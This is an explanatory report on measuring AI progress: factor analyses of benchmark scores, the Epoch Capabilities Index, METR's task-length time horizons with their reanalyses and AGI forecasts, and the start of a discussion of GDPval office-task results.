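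Even then, someone may find a better method after the model's release, and most of these methods are cheap enough for outsiders to try. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before a model's tested abilities reach the level considered dangerous.

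## Whether one general ability explains scores on different tests

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Correlations between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, were nearly as high as those within a category.

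Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. One explanation is that they have a general ability that helps with every test. If so, a few good tests could measure that ability, and developers who raised it would improve scores on all tests. Psychologists have argued about the same pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that scores on different mental tests rose and fell together and proposed "general intelligence" as the cause. AI researchers now apply his method, factor analysis, to models' test scores.

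### From a table of scores to a factor

The method starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. Because tests use different scales, researchers subtract the column's average from each score and divide by the column's standard deviation. A model with a 1 in the coding column therefore scored one standard deviation above the average model on the coding test. Next, they calculate the correlation between every pair of columns.

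If scores on different tests are highly correlated, a single number for each model can reproduce most of the table of scores. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models, called the first component. Factor analysis is similar but sets aside variation specific to one test. When one factor explains much more variation than the others and every test contributes positively to it, researchers call it a general factor.

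If *k* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed twelve tests with an average correlation of 0.79. The formula gives (1 + 11 × 0.79)/12, or 81%, close to the 79.4% Zhu found. The figures differ slightly because 0.79 is an average of rank correlations, while the component is calculated from ordinary ones. For twelve unrelated tests, the formula would give about 8%.

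A large first component is therefore another way of describing the high correlations. It adds no further evidence and doesn't show what causes them.

### How large the factor is

According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in people's scores. In AI models it is usually larger. The best-known early study, by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024), used 591 models and twelve tests. The average correlation was 0.73, and the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor "achievement" rather than intelligence, because it looked like accumulated knowledge and they saw little sign of skill at unfamiliar problems. Their models came before OpenAI's o1, so that judgement is now out of date.

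Later studies found a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor behind ten popular benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a first factor that explains almost 70% of the variance. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a dominant factor across six creative domains. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) reports the lowest figure, about half of the variance. Epoch used only benchmarks from 2023 onwards and estimated many missing scores.

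| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 82% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

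These shares are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different methods and some count only the variance that tests have in common.

Researchers agree less about how many smaller factors there are. Zhu cites one study that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60 models. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to the choice of models and tests. The count also depends on the rule for keeping factors. Parallel analysis, a common rule, keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data with the same number of models and tests would usually produce. By that rule Zhu's twelve tests have one factor, but another standard criterion would have kept four.

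### Bigger models and newer models

Ryan Kearns suspected that the general factor mostly reflects model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, he compared the scores of 4,395 open models, with under 1 billion to over 140 billion weights, on 19 kinds of puzzle from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The puzzles range from spotting sarcasm to working out what shape a piece of code would draw. The average correlation between scores on different kinds of puzzle was 0.64. When Kearns subtracted the score expected for a model's size from its actual score, the average correlation between the differences was 0.48.

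Size therefore explains part of the factor, but much of it remains. Kearns goes further and calls the factor illusory, because it broke into smaller pieces in a statistical model that included size. But it broke up in almost the same way in a version that left size out and only allowed scores to follow an S-shaped curve, so the curve seems to explain most of the breakup.

A general factor that tracks model size can still reflect real ability. Ten-year-olds beat six-year-olds at reading, arithmetic and drawing, so a study of both ages would find a strong general factor that tracks age. The older children's abilities would still be real, but researchers would need to check whether, among children of the same age, those who did better on one test also tended to do better on the others.

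Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu used release date instead. The data came from the 6 July 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests every model in the same harness. It listed 548 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, and 96 had scores on all twelve tests. Eight tests cover areas such as scientific knowledge, physics and following instructions. Zhu calls the other four "economic" because they imitate paid work or multi-step tool use. One is GDPval, a test of professional tasks.

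Zhu fixed four hypotheses, with thresholds, before doing the analysis. The table splits the one about release date into its two parts.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of shared variance | Met: 74.5% |
| The main factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of it | Met: 50.5% |
| The factor shrinks once date is removed | By at least 15 percentage points | Missed: 14.9 points |
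| The economic tests form a factor of their own | A separate factor after removing date | Not met |
| Several factors predict the economic tests better than one index | Clear gain overall and on most of the four | Met, by a small margin |

To remove the effect of date, Zhu measured how much better or worse each model did than was usual for its release date, then repeated the factor analysis on those differences. The drop of 14.9 points was a near miss, but that means little because the 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7. When Zhu counted each model once instead of once per reasoning setting, the drop was 24.1 points.

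Krakauer made a similar adjustment with 22 models and four older tests, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 93% to 81%. Newer models are better at nearly everything, which inflates that share, but models from the same period also tend to be consistently strong or weak across different tests.

### Do tests of paid work measure something else?

The economic tests grouped together when Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors. But their factor also included a general-knowledge quiz that penalises made-up answers, and the quiz was more closely tied to the factor than two of the economic tests were. The factor looks like a loose mixture of recent skills.

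Zhu also hid one economic test at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven tests. A single index, the simple average of those eleven, explained 77.1% of the variance in the hidden test. Using three factors instead raised this to 80.8%. The gain was unlikely to be chance, but it depended on the prediction method. Linear methods fitted best and predicted better with the three factors, while methods based on decision trees predicted better with the single index. The three factors also improved predictions of the eight non-economic tests, by slightly more on average, so the gain is not evidence of an ability specific to paid work.

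These are all predictions of test scores from other test scores. The same company ran all twelve tests, and the eleven used to predict each economic test included the other three economic tests. If every test on the leaderboard overstated models' abilities in the same way, the scores would still predict one another very well. Zhu acknowledges that the results leave open whether the scores predict performance on real professional tasks.

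### Whether reasoning models broke up the factor

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in early 2024 and then began to splinter. He divided models into four periods and analysed each separately, using one test of general knowledge, two of mathematics and one of coding.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
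| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models. Krakauer suggests that these models separated two abilities that had previously improved together: searching deeply for an answer and recalling a wide range of facts. This is reasonable because reinforcement learning on mathematics need not teach a model any history.

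But the evidence for it is very weak, because the last group has only four models. By a rough calculation, four models with random scores on four tests would give a first component of about 60% on average, so 64% can't show much about the structure of their abilities. By then, the best models also scored above 90% on several of these tests, which left little variation to correlate. Krakauer says that the data can't confirm a second factor. When he pooled all the models, the first component stayed above 90% throughout.

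He also reports that after he removed the general factor, most of the remaining correlations between five tests were negative, averaging −0.24, which he takes as a sign of hidden specialisation. But all five tests had nearly equal weights in the general factor, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. If a model is above its own average on one test, it has to be below it elsewhere. Five numbers that always add up to zero and vary by similar amounts have an average correlation of about −0.25, whether or not the models specialise.

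Scores in competition mathematics still correlated with scores in graduate-level science, and scores in school arithmetic with scores in coding. But the correlation between competition mathematics and science was 0.92 in one period and 0.13 in the next. Variation like this is expected with groups of seven or eight models.

Zhu's data suggest that the general factor persisted after reasoning models were introduced. In July 2026, nearly two years after o1, the average correlation across twelve harder tests was still 0.79.

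### A test of common sense

If scores mostly reflect general ability, a benchmark's name may be a poor guide to what it measures. To examine this for common sense, Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 open models on four well-known commonsense benchmarks, with questions such as what is likely to happen next in a story or how to use a household object. They then tested the same models on eight related tasks, including recognising sarcasm, tracking a person's false beliefs and judging whether a series of physical events is possible.

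The benchmarks were poor predictors of which model would do best on a task. On average, a model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places out of 23. Unrelated rankings would have differed by an average of 7.7 places. Strong positive correlations appeared mainly for the tasks about false beliefs and physical events.

Gevers and Daelemans tested whether even these correlations came from common sense by removing the effects of model size, model family and scores on three other tests, in grammar, mathematics and science. No correlation between a commonsense benchmark and a related task remained statistically significant. The benchmark for social common sense predicted social tasks better than it predicted other tasks, but it didn't predict them clearly better than the other commonsense benchmarks did. Pairs of benchmarks meant to measure the same kind of common sense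 correlated more weakly than other pairs.

With 23 models and so many adjustments, a real effect could easily go unnoticed. A different analysis, which predicted results for a model family that had been left out, did find one. Adding commonsense scores to the other information raised the share of variance explained on physical events from 4% to 45%. On false beliefs, the prediction went from worse than guessing the average to explaining 48% of the variance. Gains on the other tasks were smaller or depended on the scoring method.

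The study also shows that scores on different tests do not always rise together. Scores on several commonsense benchmarks had significant negative correlations with one of the two measures of success on a task about what speakers imply without saying it. Some tasks had as few as 31 questions, and the researchers scored models by the probabilities they gave to set answers, which may not match how the models behave in conversation. Still, the near-universal positive correlations between tests on popular leaderboards may partly reflect which tests became popular.

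### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the idea of one general ability by giving each model a single score, even though no model has taken every test. It now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where they fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded that work and employed two of the five researchers.

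The method assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch chooses the values of C, D and α that together best match all the known scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

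Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. On the easy one, an old model scores 50% and a newer model scores 88%, which puts the newer model 20 points higher on the ability scale. On the hard one, the newer model scores 50% and the latest model scores 88%, so the latest model is another 20 points higher. That puts it 40 points above the old model, although those two never took the same test.

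Slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. A model needs about 35 more points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar strength better, while WeirdML remains useful over a wider range of model strengths.

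A single number for each model predicts its benchmark scores fairly well, explaining 81% of the variance on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Ho and colleagues write that such a number can't fully capture a model's capabilities, and the prediction errors had a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test that uses images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted.

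Flaws in the benchmarks also affect the index. Epoch AI warns that the index will overrate models whose developers trained them heavily for particular tests, and that developers of open models may do this more than other developers.

### Whether the index has equal units

Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on the index should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no measure of AI capability, including this index, has equal units in this sense. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets 4.

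Lewis compares the index to IQ. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 IQ points are equal because test makers fit the scores to a bell curve, not because anyone has found that they represent equal amounts of intelligence. The S-shaped curve in the formula for Epoch's index likewise sets the size of each step. Under that curve, a rise from 95% to 99% on a benchmark counts for about 1.7 times as much as a rise from 50% to 73%. It would count for only 1.1 times as much under a slightly different S-shaped curve that statisticians often use, which is based on the bell curve. Both curves can fit the scores about equally well. If each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

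This affects claims about the speed of progress, such as Epoch's finding that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Lewis suggests that the tests may have caused some of that acceleration. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, and so did many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which those models are good at. The newer benchmarks separate models more sharply, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. The general ability the index measures may therefore have shifted towards what the new models do best. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Epoch found a similar acceleration in a set of mathematics tests, but not in WeirdML.

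Lewis is right that we can't conclude from the index that "AI improved twice as much this year as last year" without an assumption about units. But the index is still useful. The order of the models hardly depends on the choice of curve, so o3's lead over GPT-4.5, which predicts text better, is informative even if nobody can say what 12 points of capability means. An abrupt acceleration is also harder to dismiss as an artifact than a gradual one, because smoothly stretching the scale can remove a gradual change in slope but not a sudden one. A sudden change would be an artifact only if the tests themselves had changed at the same moment, as Lewis suspects they did.

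### What could produce a general factor

Epoch's essay on "Claudiness" describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who raise it improve performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

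Godfrey Thomson made a related objection to Spearman in 1916. He showed that tests can correlate without any general ability if each test draws on many small skills and the tests share some of them. If there were 100 unrelated skills that counted equally, and each test used a random 79 of them, two tests would share about 62 skills, or 79% of the skills each one uses. Their scores would have a correlation of about 0.79, which is the same as Zhu's average.

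The skills in this example stand for anything models differ in, such as reading a long question carefully or following a required format. Training data could have a similar effect. Companies train on much of the same public text, and a company that collects more of it, or filters it better, will tend to improve its model at history, chemistry and coding together.

Epoch AI also examined the second component, which was only borderline significant but separated Anthropic's models from OpenAI's. Models at the Claude end were better at working as agents than their general level implied, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. AI companies' heavy spending on training tasks for particular industries is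 also evidence for it, since they would have less reason to buy such tasks if one kind of training improved everything.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. The truth may well lie between the two worlds. Language models can do many things that nobody specifically trained them to do, so some ability must be shared, though how much is hard to determine.

More correlations across finished models won't settle whether one general ability explains the scores, because each company changes many things at once. A developer could settle it by training a copy of one model only on mathematics and measuring how far its scores on law, planning and conversation rise. Epoch suggests finding an uncontaminated test of something unusual and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what a model has seen in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.

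For forecasts, the main difference between a deep factor and a contingent one is the cost of progress. If the factor is deep, progress on easily scored tasks should bring progress on other tasks at little extra cost. If it is contingent, scores can still rise on every test, but only while companies keep paying for the data and computing power that each ability needs.

### A general factor does not make a model general

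A general factor describes how models differ from one another, whereas definitions of AGI set a level that a single system has to reach. The invented scores below illustrate how much these two measures can differ.

| Model | Coding | Remembering last week's work |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1% |
| B | 70% | 2% |
| C | 90% | 3% |

The two tests correlate perfectly, and the first component accounts for 100% of the variance, but even the best model forgets almost everything. Factor analysis can't reveal this because it first subtracts each test's average, which discards the information that every model is bad at remembering.

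An ability that all models lack drops out of the analysis. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero for storing new memories. If every model in a study scored zero on this ability, the scores would not vary and the researchers would have to leave them out. The remaining tests could still produce a strong general factor.

The absence of a general factor would not show that models are narrow, either. Krakauer expects a single component to account for performance across tasks as AI approaches AGI, and he takes the split into several components in his data as a sign that AI is not moving toward AGI. But if every model mastered every test, their scores would not differ, so no general factor could be found even though the models were general.

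## The length of task AI can finish as a measure of progress

Points on a capability index have no obvious meaning outside the index. METR's time horizon instead measures tasks by how long they take people, and gives the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons on software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Some of the best-known forecasts of AGI extend this trend.

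### From timing people to a horizon

METR starts with tasks that take people very different amounts of time. Identifying which of four files is a shell script (a small program of typed commands) takes about 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, writing a program that converts data between two formats takes 56 minutes, and making a tool for testing trades run 30 times faster takes about 8 hours. A program scores every task.

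METR hires people with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. It gives them the same instructions it gives the models and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs 2 hours and another needs 8, the task counts as 4 hours long. When METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's or a researcher's estimate.

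Each model tries each task several times (about eight in the original paper), and every attempt counts as either a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the probability of success *p* on a task of length *t*:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The constant β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of *h* and β that best match each model's results.

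METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These two figures determine the whole curve. When *p* is 80%, (t/h)^β equals 1/4. Since 12 hours is 10.3 times 70 minutes, 10.3^β equals 4, so β is about 0.595. For a 40-hour task, (40/12)^0.595 is about 2.05, so the predicted chance of success is 1/3.05, or 33%.

| Length of task for a person | Predicted success of Opus 4.6 |
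|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 17% |

No task in the set takes longer than 30 hours, so the last two rows depend entirely on the shape of the curve.

Other curves give different answers. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores the idea that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. Opus 4.6's success rate would then halve with every extra 12 hours of work, and it would complete a 40-hour task 10% of the time. The 80% horizon would also be about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter, and for Opus 4.6 it is ten times shorter.

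That tenfold gap is partly an artifact of the logistic curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the curve. To measure the effect, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better, yet the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. On the new curve, its chance of completing a 40-hour task is only about 20%.

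A time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can do, though people often take it to be how long the model can work without help. Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do. A long list of short jobs doesn't count as a long task. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

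A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model may succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### How fast horizons have grown

The 50% horizon rose from about 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and estimated that the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). They noted that o3 was above the line, so growth might have sped up since 2024.

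In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, the same as with the old tasks and the latest models. But the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

Some of this apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks. With the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Another reasonable set of tasks could therefore give a different trend for the same models.

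METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set adds tasks that take people far longer, as well as more open-ended tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on the open-ended ones.

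The update estimates that the length of task AI can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, which means it grows about tenfold a year.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, since 2019 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
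| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

These estimates use different tasks and cover different years, so the November figure doesn't show that growth slowed from 17-fold to 10-fold. *METR Time Horizons*, a response to the January release, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of companies' computing power. Even if that slowdown has begun, growth is still faster than one doubling every seven months.

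### Why the newest horizons are so uncertain

In May 2026, METR added an estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is 6.5 times the lower end, an improvement that would take almost ten months even at tenfold growth a year. The estimate was therefore too imprecise to tell whether Mythos Preview was months ahead of the trend or months behind it. METR also warned at the time that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

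The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people 8 hours or more. METR calculates a confidence interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and the model's attempts, then calculating the horizon for each sample. When a model solves most of the long tasks, the result depends on the few it fails, and a sample that leaves those out gives a very long horizon.

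A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to just over 7. METR traced almost all of the drop to a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the scores were legitimate because the model is generally good at this kind of optimisation.

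*How to game the METR plot* raised a similar objection about the models of 2025, whose horizons were between 1 and 4 hours. METR had only 14 tasks in that range, and their topics were public, so a company could easily improve its result, perhaps without meaning to. One reply accepted that individual estimates were noisy and easy to game but pointed out that the case for exponential growth also rests on six years of earlier results and on similar trends in other datasets.

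The human times are uncertain too. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. By its analysis, 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four.

Such errors don't cancel out for the longest tasks. If METR lists a task at 25 hours, close to the top of the range, there is a good chance that someone overestimated it. A model that solves it then gets too much credit. METR's rough correction for this reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes, but the right correction could be anything from zero to 60%.

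The long-run trend is more reliable than any single horizon. If METR's human times are all double what they should be, every horizon is too, but the doubling time is still correct. Even an error that affects only the newest model has little effect on the seven-year trend. Going from GPT-2's 2 seconds to 12 hours takes about 14 doublings, and halving the 12 hours removes only one of them.

The same error can matter a great deal when measuring progress over a few months. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, and Opus 4.6 was only 1.2 doublings ahead, so halving the Opus 4.6 horizon would erase almost all of the improvement. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026) about the limits of the measure, reports a colleague's warning that errors in the long tasks could have led METR to misjudge the acceleration in 2025.

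### What outside reanalyses found

METR's curve assumes that doubling a task's length always makes it harder for a model by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests this assumption. It uses the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task is for AI, then fits a flexible curve relating that difficulty to how long the task takes humans.

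In METR's task set, difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A 25-minute task is therefore typically little harder for a model than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve on tasks they had left out of the fitting. It predicted success better than the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures, though the margin was not always statistically clear. Much of the gain was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

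The statistical model also gives each AI model an ability score that doesn't depend on human time. After rescaling, these scores nearly match the horizons from the straight-line method. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability on software tasks than of exact task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that difficulty could flatten or jump again among longer tasks, and that a method assuming a straight line would not reveal it.

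METR treats the time people take to complete each task as exact when it calculates time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for uncertainty in those times. Doing so changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis and widened the confidence intervals for individual horizons by 14%.

A systematic error would distort the horizons more. If METR's times were all too long or all too short, by as much as people's times typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon would really be about 5 hours or about 28. This calculation is hypothetical, and ErnestScribbler did not find that METR had made such an error.

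METR also leaves out failed human attempts when it estimates how long tasks take people. Someone who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish, and including such attempts raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%. METR omits them because people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that might change the doubling time. If it did, METR's times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. The newest models' horizons would then also be too short, and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate.

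Another reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the success rate more than the easy ones raise it. In METR's own checks, by contrast, reasonable alternative curves raised recent 80% horizons by up to 100%. The disagreement matters a lot to someone deciding what to delegate to a model today, but less for forecasts, which would change by at most about a year if the error were corrected, by the reanalysis's estimate.

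### From longer tasks to AGI

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and forecast that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would have to double 3.8 times to reach a month. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach a month in spring 2028 and a working year, or 2,000 hours, in mid-2030. At the faster rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a month in spring 2027 and a year in spring 2028.

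These dates apply only to software tasks like METR's. METR says that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours. In follow-up work, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about 2 minutes.

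METR answers that horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially. If they keep pace with those in software, a field with horizons 100 times shorter is two years behind software if horizons grow tenfold a year, or almost four years behind if they double every seven months.

This answer works only where longer tasks are reliably harder for models. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer use, found that agents struggled with 76% of the tasks that took people over two hours, but also with 44% of those that took under 30 minutes. It attributes part of the difference to the demands of seeing and interacting with the screen. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and a model's success rate. Kwa expected price to be a decent indicator of the hours a job takes and still doesn't know why it failed to predict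 success.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones for 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. The average rating was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but Kwa and colleagues found that performance had improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier tasks. This is somewhat reassuring, but even the messier tasks in the set were fairly tidy.

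Another objection is that the people METR timed were new to each project. When METR tried the method on problems from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The models' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times. If the same ratio applied everywhere, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work by someone who knew the project well.

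METR pays its testers by the hour, with bonuses for success and for finishing faster than everyone else. This encourages them to work fast, so their times may be short for newcomers, but people already familiar with the work would still be faster. METR accepts this and recommends comparing its two-hour tasks with what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

METR's broader defence is that the growth rate matters more than the exact horizons. If every horizon is ten times too long, AI would reach a given horizon one year later than forecast at the November rate, and slightly less than two years later at the older one. But this assumes that horizons are overestimated by the same factor as tasks get longer. Knowing the people and history of a project probably matters more over six months than over two hours. If so, the gap between METR's tasks and real work would widen with task length.

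Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work to argue, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the gap is already widening. In the note, Kwa is also cautious about very long horizons. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most jobs that take people months involve working with others. If a model had a three-year horizon, METR's data could not show whether it would need a manager's feedback along the way.

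Doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work that people can hand over. A model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. Some jobs are worth automating only if the model succeeds more than 98% of the time. METR's formula gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of 19 seconds, but this number means very little. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them.

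No one knows whether the growth in task length will stay exponential. A system that could do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. Kwa therefore thinks there is a good argument that, on the way to AGI, each doubling will eventually take less time than the one before. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model includes a parameter for how quickly the doublings speed up. There is very little data for estimating this parameter, and changing it can move the forecast for the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

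## How models with high scores perform in real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program checks whether the model has succeeded. In paid work, a client or manager judges the result, the instructions are often incomplete, and someone has to deal with the consequences of mistakes. Researchers have studied models under conditions that resemble paid work to varying degrees. Their studies range from tests on office tasks with full instructions to analyses of records from companies that use AI every day.

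### Office tasks with full instructions

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests the kind of computer work that professionals hand to a boss or client. It covers 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

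For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with the professional's. The files didn't have labels showing who made them, though Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The judgements were noisy, since two experts judging the same pair agreed only 71% of the time. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors would probably do better.

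Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out how much time a model could save. The professionals needed 404 minutes on average to do a task, and a reviewer needed 109 minutes to judge a model's attempt. Suppose a professional asks the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if the model's work isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

M is the model's working time, R is the review time, H is the time to do the task by hand and w is the model's success rate. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes and w was 39%, so the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. That is 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. The last column of the table assumes that the professional keeps asking until the model succeeds.

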